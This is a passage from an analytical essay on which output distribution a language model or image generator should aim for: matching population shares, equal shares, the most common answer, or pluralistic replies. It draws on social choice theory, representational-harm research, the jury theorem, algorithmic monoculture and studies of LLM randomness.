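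The argument from simulation is hard to dispute but narrow. It gives no reason for a chatbot to answer an ordinary user as a randomly chosen member of the public would. Even a pollster may not need this, because a single reply stating the expected percentages would do. GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split that it failed to produce when Jang and colleagues sampled it repeatedly. Simulated societies do need separate draws, because each agent needs an opinion before it can argue with the others.

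### Equal influence by lot

The remaining argument comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Under a rule called random dictatorship, everyone fills in a ballot, one ballot is drawn at random, and its first choice wins. Each option's chance of winning equals the share of people who rank it first. If a model applied this rule to every prompt, with the survey respondents as voters, its answers to the inequality question would be split 55/20/15/10. Giving each person an equal chance of deciding each answer therefore produces population matching.

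When one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it wins outright. Averaging can reward lying. If a developer set a model's politics at the average of people's reported positions on a scale, a moderate could pull the result closer to their own view by reporting an extreme one.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that this resistance to lying is very rare. The theorem covers every rule that takes rankings without ties and assigns each option a probability of winning. If no voter can gain by misreporting, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either a single voter's ballot determines the outcome or only two options, fixed in advance, can win.

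A corollary, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, adds the conditions that there are at least three options and that an option never wins if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. This excludes rules that choose between two fixed options, because all the voters might prefer a third. A rule controlled by one voter must always pick that voter's favorite, because otherwise it could pick something else even when everyone shared the same favorite. The remaining rules are lotteries over dictators, which select one voter by chance and pick that voter's favorite. If every voter must also have the same chance of being selected, the only possible rule is to draw a voter's name from a hat and pick that voter's favorite.

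Gibbard calls the drawn ballot "unattractive" and describes all such lotteries as "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Some of that criticism applies less to a model, which makes a new draw for every prompt instead of settling a community's policy once, but two problems remain.

One weakness of matching the population is that it neglects compromise. Suppose half the public rates one answer 10 out of 10 and another 0, the other half rates them the opposite way, and everyone rates a third answer 9. A model that samples from people's first choices gives answers that each person rates 5 on average, and it never produces the third answer, which everyone would have been happy with.

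The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The loss was limited in the four sets of human choices the paper examined, which included 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot responses. Even so, some of the 2,387 did worse under the rule than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

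Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, in their model of preferences, a developer would not need a separate system for each voter. The random outputs of one model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, because randomness acts as a compromise between people who disagree. Their result is for choices between two responses. With three or more, the usual training data may not contain enough information, because raters mostly compare responses in pairs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no method can recover a random dictatorship from pairwise preferences alone. For example, half the people in one town might rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, while in a second town half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both towns, yet matching would give X half of the outputs in the first and none in the second.

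"Equal influence" can also mean an equal vote rather than an equal chance. Majority rule gives each person one vote, and on the inequality question it would select the minimum wage every time. Brandt notes that with two options, majority rule also satisfies more people on average than a proportional draw. The draw, however, protects against the "tyranny of the majority", since people with a minority view sometimes get their way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats alignment as a choice among such rules and favors a different one, which always picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if one exists.

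For images, the closest counterpart to an equal vote is equal-person allocation, Zheng and colleagues' term for counting every resident equally toward who appears. Under this rule, women would appear in 49.8% of images of US chief executives. The argument from truthfulness more naturally supports 33.0%, the share of women among actual chief executives. Two of the main reasons for matching a population can therefore favor different populations.

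### Harmful views and popular falsehoods

Sorensen and colleagues concede that a matching model often expresses common opinions even when they are harmful. If 30% of a population holds an ethnic prejudice, the model would express it in 30% of its replies to a relevant question. A chatbot's users would not want this, but a researcher simulating that population would, because leaving out its prejudices would make the simulation misleading.

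The objection applies to the other two targets as well, so all three need a filter. With four possible answers, uniform outputs would express the prejudice 25% of the time even if only 2% of people held it. Modal answers would exclude harmful views held by a minority, which is a real advantage over matching, but they would produce the prejudice every time in a population where most people agreed with it.

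Falsehoods are a more serious problem because they bring two of the arguments for matching into conflict. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If 30% of people believed this, a matching model would assert it 30% of the time, and each assertion would be false, whereas it would be true to say that 30% of people believe it.

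The word "calibration" can obscure the difference. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 95% likely to be true, but 30% of people reject it. A calibrated forecaster says "95% likely" every time, while a model calibrated to the population denies the claim in 30% of runs. Evans and colleagues count good calibration as part of broad truthfulness, but by calibration they mean a speaker's awareness of the limits of its own knowledge, which doesn't support copying the public's errors.

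Defenders can reply that matching was meant only for questions without established answers. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from merely reasonable ones. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree on it. A model could state the correct answer where there is one and match the population's answers elsewhere.

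Many contested questions, though, are partly factual. Evans and colleagues use the effect of minimum-wage laws on unemployment as an example of a question on which people reasonably disagree. They would allow an AI system to take a side if it expressed suitable uncertainty, but suggest that it would be negligent to state flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. A model that matches the population could meet this standard by hedging the factual claims in each answer, even when the people it represents are more confident.

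### One user, one draw

A model's answers can match a population's only over many runs, and most users ask once. One in ten people who put the inequality question to a matching model would be told that the best policy is lower taxes on the wealthy, without being told that this was the least popular of the four answers. Wu and Bodhwani point out that calibrating a model to a population does not guarantee a suitable response for any particular user. If users want the answer they would have given themselves, a matching model gives it to 37.5% of them on average, while a model that always gives the most common answer gives it to 55%.

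One reply, suggested in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), is that when a group repeats a random dictatorship, its members can take turns, so that everyone eventually gets to choose. Brandt adds that a majority may resent the result of a draw, but this cannot happen if the group divides something, such as time or money, in the same proportions. A model that answers a million people in effect divides its replies. If it matched the population, about 100,000 people would hear the case for lower taxes, while under the modal target nobody would.

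This benefits the public as a whole, however, and disadvantages the individual. Sorensen and colleagues complain that language models often give advice "confidently but inconsistently", which affects users' judgments, and a model that matches the population would be inconsistent by design. They accept that randomness is unwelcome where a developer must tightly control a system's behavior, such as in customer support.

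The model could tell the user how common its answer is, but once a reply includes the percentages, the user has most of the information in the distribution, and it hardly matters which answer the model drew. The objection is weaker for pictures, since few users would take the sex of a generated CEO as advice.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The usual remedy for both harmful views and falsehoods is to match the population only among reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this for harmful views, borrowing a "window of reasonableness" from Overton pluralism. The model discards every answer outside a set R and rescales the rest:

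q(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), summed over every answer j in R

Excluding lower taxes on the wealthy would raise the other three shares to about 61%, 22% and 17%. The total variation distance from the population always equals the share removed, here 0.10. Removing a view held by 30% of people would put the model 0.30 away, as far as equal shares did in the original example. The result therefore represents the population less well when the excluded views are more popular.

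The set R is also hard to define. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition lets in many of the answers that the filter is supposed to remove, because a falsehood or a prejudice with 30% support would meet it. They allow for further restrictions from above, such as safety rules, and these would have to do most of the filtering.

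They also suggest a minimum level of support, which could make matters worse. A 12% threshold would remove lower taxes on the wealthy from the answers to the inequality question but keep a prejudice held by 30% of people. It would exclude the views of small minorities, which proportional outputs are supposed to protect, without removing popular errors.

Someone therefore has to judge the content of the answers. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks what counts as reasonable "and for whom". It proposes that models speak from specific social positions and treat harmful perspectives as risks or objections instead of equal voices in the debate. Someone must still decide which perspectives are harmful. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites philosophical work that separates which values to choose from who may legitimately choose them.

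Evans and colleagues face the same problem in deciding who should judge truth. They warn that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda, and that an official view could become so entrenched that nobody corrected it. Their safeguards include keeping many rulings provisional, giving little weight to precedent, and letting AI systems put forward unpopular theories with suitable caveats. These are sensible for a filter on opinions too, but they work better for facts. New evidence can show that a judge was wrong about a fact, but no comparable evidence would settle whether a widely held moral view belongs in the window.

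A developer can at least publish the choice. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) does this for image generators with a system that uses a stated target and measures outputs against it, so that users can dispute the target itself. Users could also dispute a published list of excluded answers, although the developer would still have written it.

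## The case for equal shares

If a generator matches the population, someone who looks at 30 pictures has a 74% chance of seeing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the country. With equal shares, it would show that group as often as any other. Smith and colleagues list several studies of image generators that set a uniform target, but complain that audits often adopt one without justifying it well. The fuller arguments for equal shares come from sociology and philosophy, and most predate image generators.

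### Absence as a harm

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978) that American media erased women symbolically by leaving them out, belittling them or condemning them. Women were 51% of the US population and more than 40% of its labor force, but men outnumbered them on television by about two to one. Tuchman worried that girls would learn from these portrayals which lives were open to them.

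Researchers later applied the idea to AI. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish allocational harms, such as an unfairly refused loan, from representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a group or fails to recognize that it exists. An image generator that never draws a disabled lawyer may cause representational harm even though it denies nobody a job.

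Women are about half the population, so Tuchman's figures don't favor equal shares over population matching, which sets nearly the same target for them. The two targets differ for small groups, but there the argument from absence supports only a share large enough for the group to appear, which can be well below an equal share. A group needs a share of about 9.5% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30 pictures, or about 3% if there are 100 pictures.

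Equal numbers also don't address the rest of Tuchman's complaint, since a group can appear often and still be depicted badly. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that a model can give every group exactly the right share and still depict one much worse than the others. They measure how far the generated examples of each group diverge from real examples of that group. In their simplest illustration, two groups each make up half of the outputs, but the divergence is 0.02 for one and 1.98 for the other, where the maximum is 2. When they discarded surplus images from real face generators to correct the proportions of men and women, the images of the two groups still differed in quality and variety. Their proof also covers population matching, so it is a reason to check more than proportions under either target.

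### Accurate statistics, wrongly applied

The argument from truthfulness assumes that accurate shares are the right ones to use. A story about the historian John Hope Franklin has led some philosophers to doubt this. In 1995 Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The club had few Black members and many Black staff, so statistics supported her guess.

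In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that people in a society divided by race are at a disadvantage whether they ignore accurate base rates or learn them and then work to control the associations that follow. Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief can wrong the person it is about even when the evidence supports it.

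A chatbot can make the same mistake as the woman at the club. If a user writes "my surgeon is running late" and the reply calls the surgeon "he", the model has applied a group statistic to a real person. But equal shares wouldn't fix this. If 70% of surgeons are men, a model that guesses "he" 70% of the time is wrong in 42% of cases, and one that guesses "he" half the time is wrong in 50%. It is better to write "they" or ask.

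The argument is harder to apply to an invented surgeon, because a guess about a fictional person wrongs nobody. Gendler and Basu weaken the case for matching base rates, since a figure can be accurate and still be wrong to act on, but they don't show that one half, or one third, is the right figure to use instead.

### Attributes that nobody counts

Often there is no accurate base rate to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues looked for population statistics to compare with generated characters in 12 places. They found usable figures on sex for all 12 and on religion for 11, but on sexual orientation for only six and on race or ethnicity for five. The gaps are wider for things other than people, because censuses don't cover details such as the shapes of wedding cakes.

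In these cases, a model can default to equal shares. In a study of random numbers, Ansari states that a model with no reason to prefer any option should spread its probability equally across all of them. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference.

Even without statistics, though, there can be reason to think some categories are more common than others. In a country that has never surveyed sexual orientation, surveys from elsewhere still make it very likely that most people are heterosexual, and giving each orientation the same share would ignore this. Equal shares also requires a list of categories, which often comes from the same census or survey as the figures, and a country that doesn't ask about race supplies neither the list nor the figures.

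### Minimum shares and deliberate over-representation

Strict equality is one of several ways to raise a small group's share. In the table's example, a country has 100 people in groups of 60, 30 and 10. The last column compares the smallest group's share per member with the largest group's.

| Rule | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 | Weight of a member of the smallest group, relative to the largest |
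|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population matching | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 |
| Raise any group below 20% to 20% | 53% | 27% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Give every group 20%, divide the rest by population | 44% | 32% | 24% | 3.3 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6 |
| Give the smallest group half | 33% | 17% | 50% | 9 |

Both rules in the middle guarantee everyone at least 20% but produce different distributions. Zheng and colleagues make this point about minimum shares in general. Anyone who proposes a minimum has to say which groups it covers, how large it is and how to divide what remains. The minimum also has to fit the number of groups, since a 5% minimum for each of 20 groups leaves nothing to divide and produces equal shares.

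A minimum share for each group addresses the argument from absence better than equal shares do, because the minimum can be based on how many pictures people are likely to see. It also stays closer to the population's actual proportions, so it misleads people less about who lives in a country.

Deliberate over-representation, the last row, is meant to make up for a group's absence elsewhere, such as in older films, stock photographs or textbooks. How much correction this takes depends on what else people see. If someone's idea of engineers comes from 900 existing pictures, 10% of them of women, adding 100 generated pictures that show only women raises women's share to just 19%. Zheng and colleagues allow corrective targets but require a statement of the objective, the groups affected, the size of the adjustment and its basis, and a rule for the share left over. Without such a statement, nobody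 can tell whether a skew, such as the mostly female chief executives that language models invent, is a correction or an accident of training.

### Equality of categories and equality of persons

The main objection to equal shares is the sixfold weight in the table. Each group gets a third of the pictures, so a group of ten people gets as many as the largest group, which has sixty. Zheng and colleagues point out that treating categories equally is different from treating persons equally.

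As with the survey answers about inequality, the result also depends on the choice of categories. Suppose a new census form splits the smallest group into two groups of five. Each of the four categories now gets 25% of the pictures, so the same ten people go from 33% to 50%. Each of them has 12 times the weight of a member of the largest group. The leaked DALL·E 3 instructions that listed both "Caucasian" and "White" had the same effect for white people.

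The best reply is that we should count how often each person sees someone from their own group, rather than weight per member. If a picture of a doctor from the smallest group benefits its members, it can benefit all ten at once. Under equal shares, all 100 people see their own group a third of the time. Under population matching, members of the largest group see their own group 60% of the time, and members of the smallest see theirs 10% of the time. By this measure, equal shares is the target that treats people equally. On average, though, people see their own group less often under equal shares, in 33% of pictures instead of 46%.

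This reply adequately answers the charge that the target simply confuses categories with people, but it deals less well with the splitting of categories. Defenders of the target can say that the right categories are the ones people recognize as their own, so a split is legitimate if the two halves see themselves as distinct. But then somebody has to find out how people see themselves, and the answers will differ within any group.

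People also belong to several groups at once. A generator can make half its characters women and half its characters Black while showing only white women and Black men. Giving every combination an equal share avoids this but creates many more categories. Two sexes, seven races and three age bands make 42 categories with 2.4% each, and a viewer of 30 pictures would have a 49% chance of missing any given one. With enough categories, viewers would again often see no one from a given group, which is the problem equal shares was meant to fix.

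### Equal shares of opinion

Equal shares are a plausible choice for questions of value, because the number of people who hold a moral view is not evidence that it is right. Some views that are now widely held, such as support for women's right to vote, began with small minorities. A model that gave every serious position the same share would let people hear arguments that one that matched population shares would seldom produce.

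Giving views equal shares can leave readers with a false picture of the evidence, a problem now known in journalism as false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. The reporters were following a norm of fairness, but climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

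A model that sampled the two views equally would do more damage than those newspapers. Readers of a balanced article at least saw both positions, while half of the model's users would see only the wrong one.

Defenders can limit the target to questions without established answers, as defenders of matching do. Mistakes in applying that limit matter more here, because any fringe view included by mistake gets as large a share as the most popular one. People can also propose new views to dilute the others. Adding two fringe policies to the inequality question would cut each of the original four from 25% to 17%. Under equal shares, then, whoever lists the views largely determines how often the model gives each opinion.

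### When the user asks for randomness

The objections mostly don't apply when someone asks for a coin flip or a number from 1 to 49, because the user has supplied the categories and there is no population to misrepresent. Giving many users the same answer can also do practical harm, since a predictable PIN is easy to guess and a popular lottery ticket is worth less wherever winners split the jackpot.

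Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, tested six systems on September 1, 2026. Each received 200 requests, in four wordings, for six different numbers between 1 and 49. There are almost 14 million possible tickets, so 200 fair draws would have about a one in 700 chance of repeating any ticket.

| System | Valid answers | Different tickets | Share of the most common ticket |
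|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% |
| Mistral Large | 188 | 24 | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 200 | 30 | 68.0% |

Every system's most common ticket had 7 as its lowest number, and Grok and Gemini had the same most common ticket. Grok's most common ticket made up 8% of its answers to one request for "random numbers" but 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery. Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers had stored and reused answers, which would exaggerate the concentration.

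Stored answers can't explain Ansari's results, which come from the probabilities inside open models. After training to follow instructions, the models almost never chose the lowest or highest number allowed, and they gave multiples of ten only 0% to 12% of the probability they would have in a uniform choice. Before that training, the models treated multiples of ten much like other numbers. The pattern resembles how people choose when they try to look random. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people asked for a digit from 0 to 9 said 7. Most of the tuned models also favored 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10.

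*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, found coin-flip errors in both directions. In English, GPT 5.1 gave heads in 84% of 50 flips and Grok 4 Fast in 34%, though a fair coin would fairly often land nearly as far from half as Grok did. The paper also reports near-perfect randomness from most models for four-digit PINs, with scores up to 0.99 on its index. That result is doubtful because, by the index's own formula, 50 samples from 10,000 possible PINs can't score above 0.42.

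Names are a less clear case, because "a random name" has two meanings. It could mean that every name is equally likely, or that the name belongs to a person picked at random, in which case common names would appear more often. Models produce neither distribution. *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* (Benji Smith, early 2026) describes 37,500 requests to five Claude models. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 trials of the plainest request for a male name. A longer prompt, which asked for any name from any culture, drawn from a "flat, uniform distribution", increased variety across the five models as a whole. However, Sonnet 4.5's answers became less varied, and when the prompt contained no added random text, it answered "Amara" to all 105 requests for a female name.

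Forbidding a model's most common answer tends to make it repeat another. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports the same effect in stories by 20 models, where lists of banned names shifted the repetition to other names and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries.

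Developers who specify equal shares for part of a larger task run into the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models to describe people in coats, with each of seven coat colors equally likely. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. The prompt also asked for 49.5% men, and the models produced between 2.8% and 75%. The models also had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put 47% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D.

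Zhao and colleagues also asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten models passed none of the statistical tests, not even for a uniform number between 0 and 1. The models came closer to the target distributions when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, where each number could depend on the ones before it. In ordinary use, requests come separately from different people, so a model can't see its earlier answers.

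## The case for the most common answer

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually wants one good answer, rather than the even spread of outcomes they would want from coin flips. On the inequality question, a model that targets the modal answer would always choose A, a higher minimum wage, because 55% of the imaginary public chose it. Researchers mostly treat this concentration on one answer as a defect, but a developer could also choose it deliberately, for reasons that don't depend on how training produces it.

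### One answer for one person

Suppose a model gives one answer to a person drawn at random from the survey. The chance that this person would have chosen the same answer is

agreement = Σ p(i) q(i)

| Target | Calculation | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 × 0.55 | 55% |
| Population matching | 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² | 37.5% |
| Equal shares | ¼ × (0.55 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10) | 25% |

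The sum is a weighted average of the population's shares, with the model's shares as weights. An average can't exceed its largest member, so no distribution beats putting all the weight on the most popular answer. Giving each of the K answers an equal share scores 1/K whatever the survey found. Matching the population's shares scores between the two. If the public is evenly split across all K answers, all three approaches tie.

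Psychologists call this the difference between maximizing and probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) describes two buttons, one that pays out on 70% of trials and another that pays out on the remaining 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while pressing it on 70% of trials wins only 58%. In the paper's experiment, people paid for correct guesses started by choosing the better of two shapes about 70% of the time and moved closer to maximizing over 240 trials. Guinea baboons generally maximized. Saldana and colleagues suspect that people match because they look for patterns in random sequences, so the habit is poor evidence that matching is wise. Training in statistics doesn't seem to stop people from matching. In *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021), 82 volunteers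 guessed which of two film stars would appear on a screen, and those who had taken probability and statistics classes randomized more.

The calculation assumes that an answer gets no credit unless it matches the person's own. With partial credit for near misses, the best single answer may not be the mode. Suppose 40%, 15%, 15% and 30% of people choose the four steps of a scale, in that order. The first step is the most common answer, but the second is closer to people's answers on average (1.15 steps away, compared with 1.35). The best fixed answer still does at least as well as a random one, but it is now the median.

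### The same answer for everyone

Two people who ask the same model the inequality question always get the same answer under the modal target. They get the same answer 37.5% of the time under population matching and 25% under equal shares. Two customers with identical cases can fairly complain if a model gives them different answers about a company's refund policy. Manish Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, notes that research on the stability of language models aims for answers that don't change when a user rewords a question without changing its meaning.

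Constant answers are also easier to check. Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find when every firm uses the same algorithm, because the outcomes follow directly from a single ranking. Similarly, a tester who runs a prompt 100 times has a 37% chance of missing a harmful answer that the model gives 1% of the time. If the model always gives the same answer to that prompt, the tester sees it on the first run.

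Consistency is a reason for a model to give the same answer every time, but not for that answer to be the most common one. A model that always recommended lower taxes on the wealthy would be just as consistent. The agreement calculation is a reason to choose the most common answer.

### Typical examples

When a prompt asks for an example of something, a typical one is usually the easiest to recognize. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that categories serve to give the most information for the least mental effort. They tend to form around prototypes, whose attributes are the most typical of things inside the category and the least typical of things outside it. In one study, Rosch and colleagues averaged the outlines of similar objects. People could recognize an average chair or car, but not an average piece of furniture. An illustrator who needs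 a bird that a child will recognize at a glance should therefore get something like a robin instead of a penguin.

The most common member of a category is not always a typical example. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, yet few people would draw one when asked for a bird. The argument therefore supports the example people think of most often, using base rates from people's answers rather than a count of birds.

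It also gives little support to drawing every chief executive as a man. Rosch measures how well an attribute signals a category by comparing how often it occurs inside and outside the category. Men make up 67% of US chief executives and about 50% of residents, so knowing that someone is a man raises the chance that he runs a company by only a third. A desk in a corner office is a far better clue, whether a man or a woman sits behind it. A drawing can be easy to recognize without showing typical demographics, though some survey respondents say they want only typical examples.

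Models often settle on one example, though not always the one people would choose. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models to respond to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious prototype, such as virtues, where honesty was the most common answer at 23%. But when the models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", although no word is prototypical either. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, and the models omitted popular second choices such as orange and tomato.

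A model that always gives its own most likely answer meets the modal target only if that answer is also the most common one in the population. The language models that made most of their US chief executives women did not meet it, because most actual US chief executives are men. Collapse caused by training is therefore different from a deliberate policy of giving the most common answer.

### When the majority corrects errors

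When people disagree because some of them have made mistakes, the most common answer is more likely to be correct. Slocum and colleagues, who otherwise criticize models for favoring majority opinions, concede that favoring them can help in such cases. In their training data, raters compared pairs of chatbot replies and disagreed with one another 37% of the time. Researchers think much of that disagreement is random noise.

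Suppose that all disagreement between raters is error, so that one reply in each pair is better and every rater has the same independent chance of missing it. A disagreement rate of 37% would then mean that each rater is right about 75% of the time. A model that reproduced the raters' split would choose the worse reply in about a quarter of cases, while one that followed the majority of five raters would do so in about a tenth.

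The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing correctly. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time. If the probability is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2% of the time.

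In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind such results is that one option is objectively correct. The question about inequality doesn't meet this assumption as long as people disagree about what "best" means. Someone who prefers a universal basic income because they value security over growth hasn't made an error that a larger survey could cancel out.

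Independence matters because voting can cancel out only errors that voters don't share. Suppose that on one topic in five a popular misconception leads everyone to the wrong answer, and that on the other four each voter is independently right 75% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a basic tension between independence and competence. Shared evidence, for instance, can make voters better informed but lead them to make the same mistakes. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

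### One answer for millions

The main objection to always giving the most common answer is that a rule can be best for each answer but bad for the whole set. If a model applies this rule to the inequality question, the 45% who prefer something else never see their view, and the other 55% never see an alternative.

Always giving the most common answer can hurt even a single user when several attempts are possible. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, although 60% of the solutions people prefer use a different method. A model that always uses the more popular method never solves the problem, while one that chooses coordinates 40% of the time has a 92% chance of trying them at least once in five attempts.

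The loss can be much greater when everyone shares the same risk. Lo and colleagues describe an imaginary population from earlier work by Brennan and Lo. In 70% of generations, everyone who chooses *a* has three offspring and everyone who chooses *b* has none. In the other 30%, the results are reversed. Always choosing *a* produces the most offspring on average, but if everyone does so, the population dies out in the first bad generation. If each individual instead chooses *a* with 70% probability, a large population roughly doubles in good generations and shrinks by about a tenth in bad ones. By analogy, a million people who follow the same mistaken financial advice will lose money together.

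*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that relying on one source can do harm even without a sudden shock. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under two conditions that hold for some standard ranking models, there is always a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which both firms prefer to use it, although they would hire better people on average if neither did.

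The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, when one firm uses it, the other does equally well by using it or by relying on its own ranking. A firm relying on its own ranking would do better if its rival did the same, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, but each firm then strictly prefers to use it.

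The damage appears limited when firms are free to choose. Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound under which the total quality of hires is at least half the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

Total quality doesn't measure how failures are distributed among people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study outcome homogenization, in which the same people fail with every decision-maker. They divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, all three reject 0.8% of applicants. With identical software, they all reject the same 20%, so the ratio is 25. In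 their experiments, training several models on the same data generally increased homogenization. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed results, and on one set of photographs, models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous.

The same calculation applies to opinions. How much the modal target excludes people depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. Suppose that on each of five questions, 55% of people hold the most common view. If people's positions are unrelated from one question to the next, fewer than 2% are in the minority on all five. If the same 45% disagree each time, as they might when opinion follows party lines, a modal model never gives their answer to any of the five.

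Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture can't leave more people jobless when the number of jobs is fixed, because once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next has to choose someone else. Their defense is much weaker for chatbot answers, because a model can give every user the same answer. They acknowledge a similar exception for film awards, where every jury can honor the same actor and a shared ranking would probably exclude more people.

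Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that people who all follow one recommendation learn little about the alternatives. In their simulations, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options, each picking whichever had the better record so far. The population identified the better option more often when it was split into groups that didn't share their records. Similarly, if a model always recommended the same way to learn a language, few users could report on the others. Hedden and Raghavan add that a little experimentation by the platform, or a few people ignoring its advice, can be enough to prevent this.

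Competition may also give users a reason to avoid the modal answer. Manish Raghavan uses the example of Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. If two players asked to name a fish beginning with S both get "salmon" from the same chatbot, neither scores. He finds that rewording a prompt changes a model's answers little, while switching to another model changes them substantially, and predicts that competitive markets will reward models with unusual answers. Parikh's results suggest that switching won't always help. Models from different companies often share the same most common answer, and those that give a different one mostly give the same runner-up. When models were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

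### Which requests the defense covers

The most common answer is easiest to defend for factual questions with one correct answer, if the developer has no better evidence than popular opinion and people's errors are mostly independent. When many answers are correct, as with "Name one Spanish-speaking country", always giving the most familiar one suits a person who needs a single example, but if a class of students all ask for a country to write about, they will all get the same one.

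On contested opinions, the most common answer has the best chance of matching a user's own view, but the jury theorem doesn't apply, and a minority's views may be left out repeatedly. Giving the most common answer is easier to defend for low-stakes recommendations than for politics.

This defense mostly fails for the sex or race of invented people. A user who asks for a picture of a CEO usually has no particular answer in mind for the model to match, and a model that always gave the most common answer would show no women in a profession that is 33% women. The defense fails completely when users ask for something random.

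## The case for several views or a user's choice

Under all three targets, a user who asks for the best way to reduce inequality gets one policy, and the dispute is over how often each policy should come up. A model could avoid the dispute by describing all four policies in one reply, or by letting the user say whose answer they want.

### Two ways around the choice

Sorensen and colleagues formally define each alternative. For a question x, the Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. The term comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A single response is Overton-pluralistic if it combines every answer in the window. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), which means its reply includes every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones.

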